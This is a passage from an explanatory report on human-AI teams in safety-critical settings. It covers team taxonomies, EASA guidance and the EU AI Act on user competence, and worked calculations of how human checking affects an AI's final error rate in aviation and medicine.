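| AI Assistant | 18 | One person, one AI | Sequential | Functional | Designated, chain | An AI suggests what a photograph shows, and a person decides. |
| Ad hoc dependency | 11 | Three or more | Intensive | Functional | Distributed, star | Four people treat a simulated patient while an AI suggests diagnoses and controls ventilation. |
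| Ad hoc forced dependency | 6 | One person, one AI | Reciprocal | Functional | Designated, chain | A person and an AI prepare food in a video game, each able to do only some of the steps. |
| Paired equanimity | 4 | One person, one AI | Reciprocal | Divisional | Distributed, star | A person and an AI collect crates in a combat game. |
| Group equanimity | 3 | Three or more | Intensive | Divisional | Distributed, star | Three or four people and an AI agree on answers to a quiz. |

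"Equanimity" here labels teams whose members do the same job, although the word usually means calmness. The types in this table add up to 42 studies, while the text of the review attributes 41 papers to them, because the paper with two studies contributed both to the AI Assistant type. Eight of the other 12 studies each had a combination that no other study shared. In one of these, Islam and colleagues had a person teach five drones how to move by demonstrating and correcting.

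An AI Assistant team and an ad hoc forced dependency team differ only in interdependence. Hughes and Habli describe an AI Assistant team as one in which the person could do the whole task alone and the AI is there to improve the result. In a forced dependency team, each side controls actions or information that the other lacks. A safety case can plan for the user of an AI Assistant to carry on alone if the AI fails, but a user in a forced dependency team would need a replacement for it.

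In all 34 studies that paired one person with one AI, communication followed a chain if one member led throughout and a star if the two shared or alternated the lead. For a pair, the communication column therefore adds no information beyond the other three characteristics.

The sample of 54 studies also included none with pooled interdependence or an external manager, although a real workplace may well have a supervisor who directs the team from outside. In 20 papers, the team's goal was to win a game, and 17 used commercial games as the setting. Only one researcher assigned the labels, though others can check them in the published data. The search would also have missed work that used only another term, such as "human-autonomy teaming".

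### How strictly to define a team

The studies are so varied partly because researchers have not agreed on what a human-AI team is. Berretta, Tausch and colleagues (2023), in *Defining human-AI teaming the human-centered way*, reviewed recent research and found that almost no publication defined the term. Writers often used "teaming", "collaboration" and "interaction" interchangeably.

Published definitions of human-AI teams differ in how much they require. Cuevas and colleagues require only that people and AI systems must collaborate and coordinate to complete a task. O'Neill and colleagues also require the machine to have a high degree of agency, communicate, convey its intentions and share an evolving understanding of the work. *Agent Teaming Situation Awareness (ATSA)* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2023) adopts a definition from research on human teams, in which members adapt to one another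 through specified roles as they pursue shared and valued goals. It distinguishes teams from groups, whose members are largely independent.

Berretta and colleagues propose an even stricter definition. The members must have unique and complementary capabilities and depend on one another in pursuing a common goal. Their roles must adapt during the work, and they need trust and a shared awareness of the situation. Nearly all of the 54 studies would meet the loosest definition, but few would meet this one, because a person who only accepts or rejects labels has the same role throughout.

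Hughes and Habli count the studies that just two of these requirements would exclude. Requiring people to perceive the AI as more than a tool would exclude all 18 AI Assistant studies, because the person stays in control and makes every final decision. Requiring the AI to have capabilities that the person lacks would exclude the seven equanimity studies, because their members do the same job. Together, these are 25 studies, or 46% of the sample. The second requirement would also exclude five studies that fall outside the five types and whose members could swap roles, which brings the total to 30, or 56%. Hughes and Habli present their count as a reason to reconsider the definition, and do not propose discarding the studies.

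Hughes and Habli give a study by Flathmann and colleagues as an example of research whose findings on leadership would be hard to transfer to an AI Assistant. In the study, a person and an AI played *Rocket League*, a kind of football with cars, doing the same job and sharing the lead. When a doctor uses a corneal classifier, the software makes a suggestion and the doctor decides. The two teams differ in all four characteristics, so a hospital's safety case for the classifier could not easily use the study as evidence that doctors will stay in charge of the diagnosis.

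The AI Assistant studies, which the strict definition excludes, would give the hospital better evidence. The hospital should therefore look for studies of teams structured like its own, whatever the researchers called them. Some appear under names such as "decision support", which Hughes and Habli treat as a separate subject.

Even when two teams are of the same type, that is not enough to justify applying a result from one to the other. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a report by a committee of US experts, describes an AI system for detecting diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease. The system was about as accurate as human specialists in controlled tests but was unusable in clinics in Thailand, for reasons that researchers discovered only in the field. The committee asks developers to study the users, the division of work, the surroundings and the range of situations that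 can arise. Hughes and Habli's types cover little beyond the division of work.

### Tool or teammate

Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist, wants designers to stop describing AI as a teammate. According to *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026), he prefers "supertool", a word meant to direct attention to human control, predictable results and clear responsibility. The paper associates the teammate metaphor with ambiguous responsibility and with designs that imitate human sociability. *Designing for Work with Intelligent Entities* (2024) also quotes Shneiderman's worry that designers will copy human abilities instead of using "the distinctive capabilities of computers".

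Hughes and Habli have a related doubt. Because researchers took their definitions from human teams, they have to judge software by human characteristics. Someone applying these definitions loosely could call a car or a calculator an interdependent team member, and it is unclear what anyone would gain by doing so.

Supporters of the word reply that it does not imply a human-like machine. The National Academies committee compares human-AI teams to people working with animals, which can be good teammates without being human. It treats control as separate from teamwork, so a person can command an AI teammate, and it warns that human-like features can mislead users. *Applying HCAI in developing effective human-AI teaming* (2023) similarly argues that team members need not have equal authority or responsibility, but acknowledges that some researchers fear a loss of human control. Both sides still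 want the person to stay in control and do not want software to pretend to be human.

Researchers still disagree about whether research on human teams helps to explain how people work with AI. The committee describes an experiment which suggests that it does. In a three-member crew controlling a remotely piloted aircraft, one member was an AI that could exchange messages with the other two in restricted natural language. It did not anticipate what information they needed, so they had to ask for it, which delayed their work on targets. The human members then began to match the AI's behaviour, and coordination broke down across the crew. An evaluator who checked only whether the AI could send and understand messages could have missed this. The committee argues more generally that a team's performance is not the sum of its members' individual performances.

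The argument from shared goals is weaker. Gao and colleagues regard software that can learn and adapt to its situation as more like a teammate than a subordinate, but software can adapt without having a goal. The National Academies committee wants teammates' goals to align but concedes that it is unclear what this means. Mutual adjustment is easier to observe than shared goals because researchers can record who changes what in response to whom.

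The tool view is not the majority position, according to *Designing for Work with Intelligent Entities*. Its critics object that its proponents test it on simple examples and neglect the complex, parallel work for which others use the word "teammate". *From testbeds to high-stakes work* (Kargarnovin, Hernandez and colleagues, 2026), a more recent review of 104 experiments and field studies, endorses treating AI as a "genuine teammate" to improve collaboration. But whether an AI is better described as a tool or a teammate may differ between systems. A program that labels photographs for a person to accept or reject is well described as a tool. The aircraft crew's AI is harder to describe that way because its patterns of behavior changed how two people worked with each other.

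The objection about responsibility is partly a prediction about how people assign blame. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with about 1,800 participants. Participants read about a two-member bank team that had made a harmful mistake with loans, such as discriminating against applicants, but were not told which member had caused it. They assigned the human 7 to 14 points more responsibility on a 100-point scale when the other member was an AI instead of a second person, even when they imagined being that human. The researchers attribute this to people seeing an AI as less free to choose its actions.

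These results count against the idea that an AI teammate lets people shift the blame onto software. They do not show whether calling an AI a "teammate" does any harm, because every participant read about a team rather than a person using a tool. The scenarios were also imaginary. In a real organisation, people may readily blame a loan officer who had no practical way of noticing the AI's mistake, so a safety case still has to show that the person could have noticed the mistake.

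### A novice and an expert in the same type of team

Of the six characteristics, only role structure has much to do with competence. "Functional" means that members have different expertise, but doesn't specify how much. Hughes and Habli's use of the label weakens even this connection. They class the AI Assistant as functional because the AI has information from its training and only the person may make the final decision. But they also write that either member could technically do the task alone, which sounds more like their definition of divisional roles. Permission to decide is a form of authority, so a person can have a "functional" role without any special knowledge of the subject.

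Tasks within the AI Assistant type require very different knowledge. Mahmood, Lu and Yin asked people to classify photographs with an AI's help. Some showed churches or golf balls, which nearly anyone could recognize well enough to reject a wrong label. Others showed dog breeds such as the Australian terrier, which are harder for someone who knows little about dogs. Hong and colleagues had people label the cells of a 64-cell embryo using AI predictions.

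If an experienced embryologist and a first-year biology student each do the embryo task with the same software, both teams are AI Assistants because all six characteristics are the same. In each team, the AI makes a prediction and the person then decides. The roles cannot be swapped, the person leads, and the AI reports to them. Both people work at the computer that runs the software, as part of a continuing job.

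Suppose the software confuses two neighbouring cells. The embryologist can work out the labels independently and may see that the prediction does not fit the cell's position. The student may have no answer of their own to compare with the prediction, and so can only judge whether it looks plausible. Hughes and Habli's description of the type assumes someone who could do the task alone, but none of the four characteristics that define it requires this ability. The student's team therefore counts as the same type as the embryologist's, even though the student depends on the AI far more. If a safety case relies on the embryologist to catch mislabelled cells, the shared type is no evidence that the student could take the embryologist's place.

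Kargarnovin and colleagues cite a healthcare review which found that the effectiveness of human-AI teams depends on several factors, including the mode of teaming and, separately, the clinician's expertise. In psychology, *Beyond team types and taxonomies* (2012) also treats skill separately, replacing fixed team types with three scales: how much members differ in skill, how much they differ in authority, and how stable the team is over time. These scales would at least prompt a developer to think about skill, but they do not measure whether the members are good at their jobs. Two people with very different skills could both be unable to recognise the same error.

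Hughes and Habli end their review with a checklist of 12 questions for researchers who report on a human-AI team. Three cover the number of members, the field of application and the goal, three cover the roles of the people and the AI and how they interact, and six cover the characteristics in the first table above. A developer could use the answers to decide which experiments resemble the planned system. None of the questions covers people's training, qualifications or skills. Hughes and Habli invite others to extend the list, and for use in a safety case it would need at least one more question, about what each person must be able to do when the AI is wrong.

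## Specifying the expected user's training, qualifications and skills

In its March 2024 guidance, EASA first asks the applicant (the company seeking approval) to list the end users who are meant to interact with the system and to give each one's role, responsibilities and expected expertise (Objective CO-01). The responsibilities include the level of teaming (none, cooperation or collaboration), and the expertise includes "assumptions made on the level of training, qualification and skills".

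The users of the landing assistant described earlier are the two pilots, who do different jobs on an approach. One flies, while the other monitors the instruments and calls out anything that looks wrong. If the company expects the monitoring pilot to check the runway outline, that is a separate role and needs its own entry in the list. The words "intended to interact" leave out people whom nobody planned for, such as a technician who cleans the camera and decides from the display that it works.

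EASA assigns a level of teaming to each user but an AI level to the whole system. A Level 2A system could therefore have one user who cooperates with it and another who only reads its output.

CO-01 requires the applicant only to identify the assumptions about expertise. EASA suggests a means of compliance for each of the next five objectives but none for this one, so developers have no official example of how detailed an entry should be. A company that wrote "qualified airline pilots" could argue that it had met the objective.

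### From users to tasks

Objective CO-02 is to identify the goals and high-level tasks that each user will pursue with the system. EASA uses the same high-level tasks, such as deciding whether to land, for classification. Expertise is easier to specify for smaller tasks, because a pilot can be good at deciding whether to land and still be slow to notice that the outline has moved.

Under CO-04, which requires the concept of operations, EASA expects the applicant to divide the high-level tasks into smaller ones as far as necessary and to write scenarios from the user's point of view. A scenario is a sequence of actions in response to a triggering event, in a given setting. For example, rain might blur the camera at 300 feet, and the assistant might outline a taxiway beside the runway. The monitoring pilot would have to notice and speak up, and the flying pilot would have to abandon the approach,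 perhaps against the assistant's recommendation. Working through the scenario produces a list of skills, most of which are easy to miss when writing only "qualified airline pilots".

EASA's guidance on failures implies that users need further skills. Where possible, the applicant should offer users a workaround when the system fails, such as a manual process, which helps only if they can still do the task by hand. The applicant may also let users switch off the AI function so that wrong outputs do not distract them, but users must first recognise that the outputs are wrong.

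The concept of operations also defines the operational domain, the conditions in which the system should work, such as weather and geography. Applicants can express these conditions as ranges and make one range depend on another. EASA doesn't ask for the same precision about the user, although the same technique would work. For example, the time a pilot needs to spot a misplaced outline depends on visibility, because a pilot in cloud can't see the runway to compare the outline with it.

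In air traffic management, the legal definition of a functional system includes procedures and human resources as well as equipment. The definition that EASA cites for airborne systems mentions only interrelated items. On a strict reading, an undertrained controller is therefore a fault within the system, whereas a pilot's lack of training makes an assumption about the system's surroundings false. As a result, different people may be responsible for finding much the same safety problem.

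Under CO-05, the applicant documents how it collects and takes account of users' input. EASA expects representatives of the end users to take part in planning, design, validation, verification and approval, but does not say how the applicant should choose them. Volunteers may well be more experienced than their colleagues, or more interested in the technology, so a system built around their comments could suit users who are more capable than average. The applicant has to document their involvement anyway, so it could also record their experience and compare it with the expertise assumed under CO-01.

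### An application to collision avoidance

*Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) applies CO-01, CO-02, CO-04 and several technical objectives to a collision-avoidance system that builds on ACAS X, which tells pilots how to manoeuvre when another aircraft comes too close. ACAS X relies on a table of precalculated data that is too large to store easily on certified aircraft hardware, so researchers have used neural networks to compress it.

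Werner and colleagues' method starts by identifying the users, their goals and their high-level tasks. The developers then write the concept of operations in five steps adapted from a general engineering standard: they describe the current system, justify the change, describe the new system, allocate the tasks and write the scenarios. They specify the operational domain in a dedicated tabular language. Werner and colleagues used the method to specify the network's operating conditions in more detail than earlier work on the same use. They note that it covers only some of EASA's objectives and cannot produce a complete assurance case.

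The method gives less guidance on describing the user. In their table of objectives, Werner and colleagues shorten CO-01, leaving out the words about teaming and about training, qualification and skills. Their account of the first step covers goals and tasks but also omits expertise. That is reasonable in a paper about operating conditions, but a developer who followed the method would have to work out how to describe the pilot's expertise without help.

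Collision avoidance already has a good model for such an entry. According to the US Federal Aviation Administration's *Introduction to TCAS II Version 7.1* (2011), the software in TCAS II, which ACAS X is meant to succeed, assumes that pilots start to respond within five seconds of a first advisory, and within two and a half seconds if the advisory then strengthens or reverses. A simulator can show whether a given group of pilots responds this quickly.

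### What makes an entry testable

A phrase like "trained operator" can describe almost anyone. An entry is testable if two people who watched the same user would agree on whether the user met it. These examples are for the landing assistant, with invented figures:

| Vague entry | Testable entry |
|---|---|
| Trained operator | Has completed the course for this software version, including 12 simulated failures |
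| Understands the system's limits | Can name, without notes, the conditions in which the outline is unreliable |
| Monitors the output | Notices an outline around a taxiway within five seconds |
| Experienced | Has flown an approach without the assistant in the past 30 days |

To write the second row, the developer has to know how the system fails. In its report, Adelard calls an AI's unwanted behaviour a pathology, and distinguishes it from its causes and from the symptoms that a person can observe. Different kinds of AI have different pathologies. For example, a language model can make up facts, whereas an image classifier may consistently rely on the wrong features of an image. General training on AI may therefore prepare users for the wrong failures.

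Some failures have no visible symptoms, such as Adelard's example of an output that is wrong but highly plausible. Users cannot detect such an error from the output alone, however well trained they are, so the entry has to specify something else they can check the output against.

### A complete user description

The table below describes the landing assistant's monitoring pilot. The figures are again invented, and a real company would have to justify each one.

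| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| User and role | Monitoring pilot in a crew of two. Compares the outline with the landing instruments and, once it is in sight, with the runway. |
| Responsibilities | Calls out any disagreement at once. Either pilot can override the assistant at any time. |
| Level of teaming | Cooperation. The division of tasks is fixed before the flight. |
| Goal and task | A safe landing. Checks the runway's position and the assistant's recommendation from 1,000 feet down. |
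| Qualification | Current airline pilot's licence and rating for this type of aircraft. |
| Training | One-day course on this software version, with 12 faulty approaches in a simulator. |
| Knowledge | The assistant can outline a taxiway, loses the runway in heavy rain, and gives no warning of the first error. |
| Skill | Calls out a misplaced outline within five seconds. The flying pilot starts to climb away within three more. |
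| Recent practice | A simulated failure in the past six months and an approach without the assistant in the past 30 days. |
| Working conditions | Landing instruments that do not depend on the camera, and no other emergency in progress. |
| Not assumed | Any knowledge of how neural networks work. |
| Upkeep | The airline checks the dates when it assigns crews, and disables the automatic mode if an entry is out of date. |

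The times in the skill row have to fit the approach. An airliner descending at 700 feet a minute loses about 93 feet in eight seconds. If the outline jumps to a taxiway at 300 feet, the crew will start to climb away at about 207 feet, just above a decision height of 200. If it jumps at 250 feet, they will start at about 157 feet, which is too late to support a claim that crews correct such errors before the decision height. The company could look for pilots who react faster, but it would probably do better to have the software remove any outline that jumps when the aircraft is below 300 feet.

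The recent-practice row distinguishes the captain with 20 years of manual landings from the first officer who nearly always lets the aircraft land itself, even though both could hold the same licence and have taken the same course. After a month of automatic landings, the captain might not meet the row's requirement either.

### What the organisation has to provide

EASA treats training as a way to reduce the risks of people not knowing enough about an AI system. It wants everyone involved in designing, producing and operating these systems to learn about topics such as basic AI concepts, the system's capability and level, human factors, ethics, safety management and information security. This awareness training includes top management, and EASA considers it equally important for instructors, examiners, regulators and inspectors. An examiner who has never seen the landing assistant fail would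 struggle to judge how well a pilot handles its failures.

Under EASA's provision ORG-07, an organisation adapts its training to AI, which includes setting out the competencies users need and changing the syllabus. Under ORG-08, organisations that operate AI systems should ensure that users' licences and certificates take account of AI. EASA expects the initial training for each licence to cover the general elements, with further elements for the particular device or environment.

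The provisions do not divide the work very clearly. ORG-07 addresses "the organisation", but EASA's suggested means of meeting it refers to "the applicant", which may be the manufacturer rather than the airline. ORG-08 gives operators a duty they can only partly perform, because an airline can train its pilots but cannot rewrite the rules for their licences. However, the terms of reference for EASA's AI rulemaking list the licensing regulations for aircrew and air traffic controllers.

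Adelard's nuclear report gives a longer list of what operators need. Digital literacy includes the ability to resolve problems with technology, and computational literacy means understanding concepts such as algorithms. AI and data literacy covers how AI systems work and fail and how to judge the quality of their data. Linguistic literacy helps with systems that process language, and ethical literacy helps with questions of fairness and accountability. Operators also need to know the nuclear application well enough to do the task themselves, by hand or with conventional tools.

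Most of these items name a subject to study but set no level or test. Adelard doesn't present the list as finished, and recommends research to define the competences, behaviour and mindset that operators need. The last item is the easiest to test, because plant staff can turn the AI off and watch the operator work. It is also the hardest to satisfy in some of the most attractive uses of AI. Adelard writes that the greatest potential benefits often lie in tasks that people and conventional software cannot practicably do, such as finding patterns in very large data sets. For such uses, Adelard suggests that designers may have to restrict the AI's outputs to a set of known safe values that other systems can monitor, although this could remove part of the benefit.

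Operators also need help from the system. Adelard wants the system to keep logs, let users question results and let them return to an earlier trusted state. A user description that includes "diagnoses faults" is unrealistic if the software keeps no record of what it did.

The adopting organisation also needs the competence to plan its use of AI, measure whether it succeeds and manage the risks. Adelard calls this organisational readiness. A well-trained operator may still hesitate to stop a system if managers treat every stoppage as a mistake.

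### User profiles for medical devices

Medical device manufacturers have written such descriptions for years. Under IEC 62366-1, *Application of usability engineering to medical devices* (2015), a manufacturer specifies the intended users and their working environment. A user profile summarises a user group's mental, physical and demographic traits, along with occupational skills and working conditions that could affect the design. This is broader than EASA's "expertise". A nurse who knows a device thoroughly may still misread its display at night without reading glasses. In aviation, pilots' medical examinations cover some of these traits separately.

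The profile also determines whom the manufacturer recruits for tests. The US Food and Drug Administration's guidance *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2016) recommends at least 15 participants from each distinct user group in the final validation test, so a company that names both nurses and patients as users would need at least 30 people. EASA's CO-05 requires user representatives but does not link the sample to the description of the users.

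Deciding what counts as a distinct group is the difficult part. The Japanese experiment gives a reason to separate corneal specialists, other ophthalmologists and residents. A manufacturer of a corneal classifier would probably have missed this distinction if it had defined the groups before testing with planted errors. It might reasonably have written one profile for all ophthalmologists, since they all have medical degrees and examine eyes.

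### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act has three articles on the competence of people who work with AI. The Act uses "provider" for the developer of a system and "deployer" for the organisation that uses it.

| Article | Who has the duty | What they must do | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Providers and deployers | Take measures to support the AI literacy of staff and others who operate AI for them | Applies, with new wording since July 2026 |
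| 14 | Providers of high-risk systems | Design the system so that people can oversee it effectively | Postponed |
| 26 | Deployers of high-risk systems | Assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support | Postponed |

The changes come from the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force on 27 July 2026. The original Article 4 had applied since February 2025 and required measures to ensure "a sufficient level" of AI literacy. According to A&O Shearman's *Digital omnibus on AI* (2026), governments in the Council wanted to make the duty voluntary, while the European Parliament wanted more prescriptive wording. Organisations must still take measures, but AI Campus' *EU AI Act* (2026) explains that they need not guarantee that every individual reaches a given level.

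The change is smaller than it may look, because the old text required organisations to act only "to their best extent". But the old text did set a standard, however loose, whereas the new duty is to support learning. An airline or hospital can now comply with Article 4 while some of its staff understand very little about the AI they use, so compliance is weak support for an assumption about any particular user's competence.

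Article 14 is closer to what a safety case needs. In the wording adopted in 2024, the provider must enable overseers to understand the system's capacities and limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, stop the system, and stay aware of automation bias. These requirements concern what the system makes possible, so a hospital could still buy a classifier with an excellent display and a clear override, then give it to a user who cannot tell an infection from an immune reaction.

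Article 26 fills that gap by requiring the deployer to choose an overseer with the "necessary competence", but the Act does not define this term. The deployer would have to look for a definition in the provider's instructions for use, which the Act describes as information about matters such as the system's intended purpose and proper use. The 2024 text of Article 9 also requires the provider, when reducing risks, to consider the knowledge, experience, education and training to be expected of the deployer. This is the Act's nearest equivalent to CO-01, though it does not require a list of users.

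Articles 14 and 26 do not yet bind anyone who runs a high-risk system. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) describes the regulation as postponing the high-risk obligations. Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes* reports that the compromise text had set dates of 2 December 2027 for systems in listed uses, such as recruitment, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

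Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, aviation rules on AI safety components must take into account the requirements in Chapter III, Section 2 of the Act. EASA drafted its 2025 proposal in response to that section. The section includes Article 14 but not Article 26, so the duty to choose competent people has to come from aviation's own rules on training and licensing.

For some other products, which included medical devices in the 2024 Act, the Commission may limit requirements that existing product law already covers. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that this power extends to Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25. The Commission could therefore relax the provider's duties on oversight, but not the deployer's duty in Article 26.

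### Who writes the assumption and who makes it true

In all these schemes, the developer describes the user and another organisation hires that user. The developer can make its safety case look stronger by describing a more capable person, at almost no cost to itself. If the landing assistant's maker shortens the assumed detection time from five seconds to three, the airline pays for the extra simulator sessions. If the airline cannot find pilots that fast, it may use the slower pilots it already has.

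The developer knows from testing which errors the system makes, and an airline cannot design the 12 faulty approaches in the training row without this information. The airline knows its rosters, its staff turnover and how often its pilots land manually. A description that the two write together is therefore more likely to be relevant and achievable. If they cannot write it together, the developer can ask one or two airlines how many of their pilots would meet each entry today.

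Sometimes there is no deployer to recruit or train users. The AI Act's definition of a deployer excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes. If someone checks a mole with a phone at home, Article 26 doesn't require anyone to ensure that they are competent. The developer has to either build training into the product or avoid assuming that the user has any skill.

### Whether a qualification is enough

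Naming a qualification is useful because an employer can check a licence in minutes and a public authority has tested its holder. A list of reaction times is much harder to verify, and a busy hospital may ignore a description that takes a day per person to check. Some qualifications also involve regular practice. European airline pilots have to renew their rating for each type of aircraft every year, and they can carry passengers only if they have made three take-offs and landings in that type, or in a simulator, within the previous 90 days.

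But examiners can only test for failures they know about. Until syllabuses change in the way ORG-08 envisages, a licence may be no better an indicator of how its holder responds to an AI's wrong suggestions than board certification was in the Japanese experiment.

A qualification is enough evidence of competence for the parts of the task that its tests cover, if the holder passed them recently and on similar equipment. For the landing assistant, the licence and type rating are good evidence that the pilots can fly a go-around, because pilots have to practise one. The company needs the simulator results to show whether the pilots would notice an outline around a taxiway, because the licence and type rating are no evidence of that.

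## How assumed competence supports a safety claim

The description of the landing assistant's monitoring pilot lists what that pilot can do. To get from there to a safety claim, the company needs an argument that connects the pilot's abilities to the number of approaches that end badly. The usual argument has five premises. The AI is sometimes wrong, but at a rate the developer knows. The user can notice when it is wrong, has time to act, has the authority and the controls to act, and then acts correctly. The company concludes that harm stays below a target. Competence helps with some of these premises much more than with others:

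| Premise | What a competent user adds | What no training can supply |
|---|---|---|
| The AI errs at a known rate | Little, beyond using the AI only where it belongs | The AI's accuracy |
| The user can notice an error | Knowledge of the subject and of how this system fails | Something to check the output against |
| The user has time | Quicker recognition and a practised response | More seconds before the harm occurs |
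| The user has authority and controls | Willingness to use them | A working override, and managers who accept its use |
| The user acts correctly | Knowledge of the procedure and recent practice | A safe action to take |

Noticing depends most on the person. Adelard distinguishes an operator's suspicion that something may be wrong from the later realisation that there is an error, and considers the suspicion to depend greatly on experience. A pilot might feel that the runway outline is a little too far left, and only then compare it with the landing instruments. A less experienced pilot may never make the comparison. Sometimes the person who becomes suspicious has to tell someone else who can investigate. A hospital technician who doubts a diagnosis, for example, has to persuade a doctor, so the argument relies on both of them and on the doctor listening to the technician.

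Practice can shorten a response only so far. The landing crew described earlier lost 93 feet before starting to climb away, and a crew that responded twice as fast would still lose about 47. Other systems leave no time for a person to respond. Adelard notes that having a person approve each decision may not suit systems built for rapid decisions or large volumes of data. With a highly autonomous system, people may be able only to read logs, look for trends and make periodic checks, so a reviewer could find every error too late to prevent any of the harm.

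The user's authority comes from the system's design and the employer. It is probably the easiest premise to document, because schemes such as EASA's already describe it. But a user with every permission and a working override can still do the wrong thing. For example, the pilots at Kegworth noticed a real fault and had full control of both engines, but shut down the undamaged one.

Acting correctly is easier if one action is safe whatever error the AI has made. A pilot who distrusts the landing assistant can climb away without working out what went wrong, but a doctor who distrusts a diagnosis still has to choose a treatment.

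To correct an error, the user has to succeed at every step. Suppose a pilot notices 95% of errors, has enough time to act on 95% of those, and acts correctly on 95% of the ones there is time for. The pilot then corrects only about 86% of the errors.

The premises are about errors, but the conclusion is about harm. Bloomfield and Rushby describe risk as the severity of a harm multiplied by its frequency, so a limit on frequency limits the risk only if the severity is fixed. In the cornea clinic, mistaking an infection for an immune reaction may be less harmful than mistaking an immune reaction for an infection. A doctor who caught nine in ten errors but missed most of the dangerous ones would do more harm than we would expect from the number of errors missed.

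### Calculating the final error rate

Three quantities determine how many errors remain after the user has checked the AI's outputs. The AI's error rate is *e*. The miss probability, *m*, is the probability that the user fails to correct an output, given that the output is wrong. The third quantity, *r*, is the probability that the user wrongly overrides an output, given that it is correct. Then:

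**final error rate = e·m + (1 − e)·r**

The first term counts the AI's errors that the user misses. The second counts the correct outputs that the user spoils.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a group of clinics handles 10,000 cases a year with an AI that is wrong in 2% of them, or 200 cases. The clinics aim for at most 15 final errors a year. Specialists miss 5% of the AI's wrong outputs, and generalists miss 40%.

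| Who handles the cases | m | r | Missed errors | Wrong overrides | Final errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody checks the AI | 100% | 0 | 200 | 0 | 200 |
| Specialists | 5% | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Specialists 70%, generalists 30% | 15.5% | 0 | 31 | 0 | 31 |
| Generalists | 40% | 0 | 80 | 0 | 80 |
| Specialists who sometimes override correct outputs | 5% | 0.1% | 10 | 9.8 | About 20 |

The clinics meet the target if specialists handle every case and never override a correct output. If generalists handle 30% of the cases, the clinics make twice as many errors as the target allows.

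The target can be met only if generalists rarely substitute for specialists. If generalists handle a share *g* of the cases, the expected number of errors is 10 + 70*g*, which reaches 15 when *g* is about 7%. If a clinic's only specialist takes one month off each year and a generalist covers, the generalist handles about 8% of the cases.

These figures are also averages. Specialists who average 10 errors per 10,000 cases would make more than 15 in about one year out of 20 by chance alone. The clinics therefore need to decide whether 15 is a long-run average or a limit for every year.

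The last row of the table shows why *r* matters. Correct outputs are 49 times as common as wrong ones, so if the specialists override even one correct output in 1,000, they add nearly as many errors as they miss and no longer meet the target. To meet it, they could override no more than about one correct output in 2,000.

Training that makes users more suspicious may therefore introduce new errors. A course full of planted errors should lower *m*, but it could also raise *r* if the trainees come to expect errors everywhere. If the specialists overrode more than about 1.9% of the correct outputs, the clinics would have more errors than if nobody checked the AI.

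A more accurate AI might also help less than the clinics hope. If an update halved the AI's error rate to 1% and the specialists behaved as in the last row, about 15 errors would remain, just within the target. But if the specialists trusted the improved AI more and *m* rose to 10%, the total would return to about 20.

A human check cannot support the most demanding safety claims when the AI is wrong 2% of the time. Bloomfield and Rushby give once in a million demands as an example of how rare a harmful failure may need to be. To meet that target, users could miss only one in every 20,000 wrong outputs and could never override a correct one.

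### When people and AI find the same cases hard

Hospitals often know how many diagnoses their doctors get wrong, but using that figure as *m* can lead a developer to badly underestimate the number of missed errors.

Suppose that the specialists, working alone, misdiagnose 2% of 9,000 clear photographs and 32% of 1,000 blurred ones, or 5% of the 10,000 cases overall. The AI also does worse on blurred photographs. It misdiagnoses 11% of them and 1% of the clear ones, which again makes 200 errors.

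If the specialists miss an AI error whenever they would have made the same mistake alone, they miss about two of the 90 errors on clear photographs and 35 of the 110 on blurred ones. That is about 37 in total, whereas a miss probability of 5% would have predicted 10. This example assumes that nobody trusts the AI too much. Automation bias would add errors, because some specialists would also give up correct diagnoses.

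The formula still works here because it does not require human and AI errors to be independent. However, *m* must be measured on cases in which the AI was wrong, and those cases must resemble the AI's errors in practice. Planting errors on easy photographs would overstate how well the doctors catch them. The researchers in the Japanese experiment avoided this by putting the false suggestions on photographs that even specialists working alone found hard.

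Human and AI errors probably coincide much more on some tasks than on others. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that people and AI systems form different models of the world, partly because people combine many senses and kinds of reasoning. They conclude that people may be poor judges of how automation behaves. The difference could also help, since a person may see at once that an AI has made an absurd mistake. Bloomfield and Rushby also find it plausible that two paired automated processes would fail independently if they work in different ways, but note that this lacks experimental and theoretical confirmation. A developer who claims that a doctor and a classifier fail independently needs evidence too.

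Confidence scores do not reliably solve this problem. Adelard warns that they are at best approximations, and that engineers should not interpret them as probabilities or base reliability calculations on them. If a clinic asks its doctors to concentrate on cases with low confidence scores, a doctor will probably look less carefully at a wrong answer that has a high score.

Adelard also describes an arrangement in which the AI raises an alert if its output differs from the operator's decision. The operator then doesn't have to notice the discrepancy unaided, and would probably still make the final decision. This could catch many slips in frequent or monotonous work. However, the AI raises no alert when it makes the same mistake as the operator, and operators who rely on the alerts may lose some of their skill.

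### Estimates from human reliability analysis

When engineers have no direct measurement of how often people fail at a task, they may estimate it with one of a family of methods called human reliability analysis. Two of the best-known methods, HEART and SPAR-H, start with a basic error probability for a type of task and multiply it by factors for conditions such as stress, poor procedures or inexperience.

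The Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique (HEART) dates from 1985 and divides tasks into nine types. *Consolidation of the HEART Human Reliability Assessment Principles* (Bell and Williams, 2016) lists some of its error multipliers. Unfamiliarity with a task can make an error about 17 times as likely, time pressure about 11 times and boredom about 1.4 times.

These are maximum values, so the analyst also judges what proportion of the condition applies. The basic error probability is then multiplied by a factor of (multiplier − 1) × proportion + 1. If the basic error probability is 2%, complete unfamiliarity raises it to 34%. If the analyst decides that half of the condition applies, the factor is 9 and the result is 18%, and if a tenth applies, the result is about 5%. The analyst's judgement can therefore matter as much as the published multiplier.

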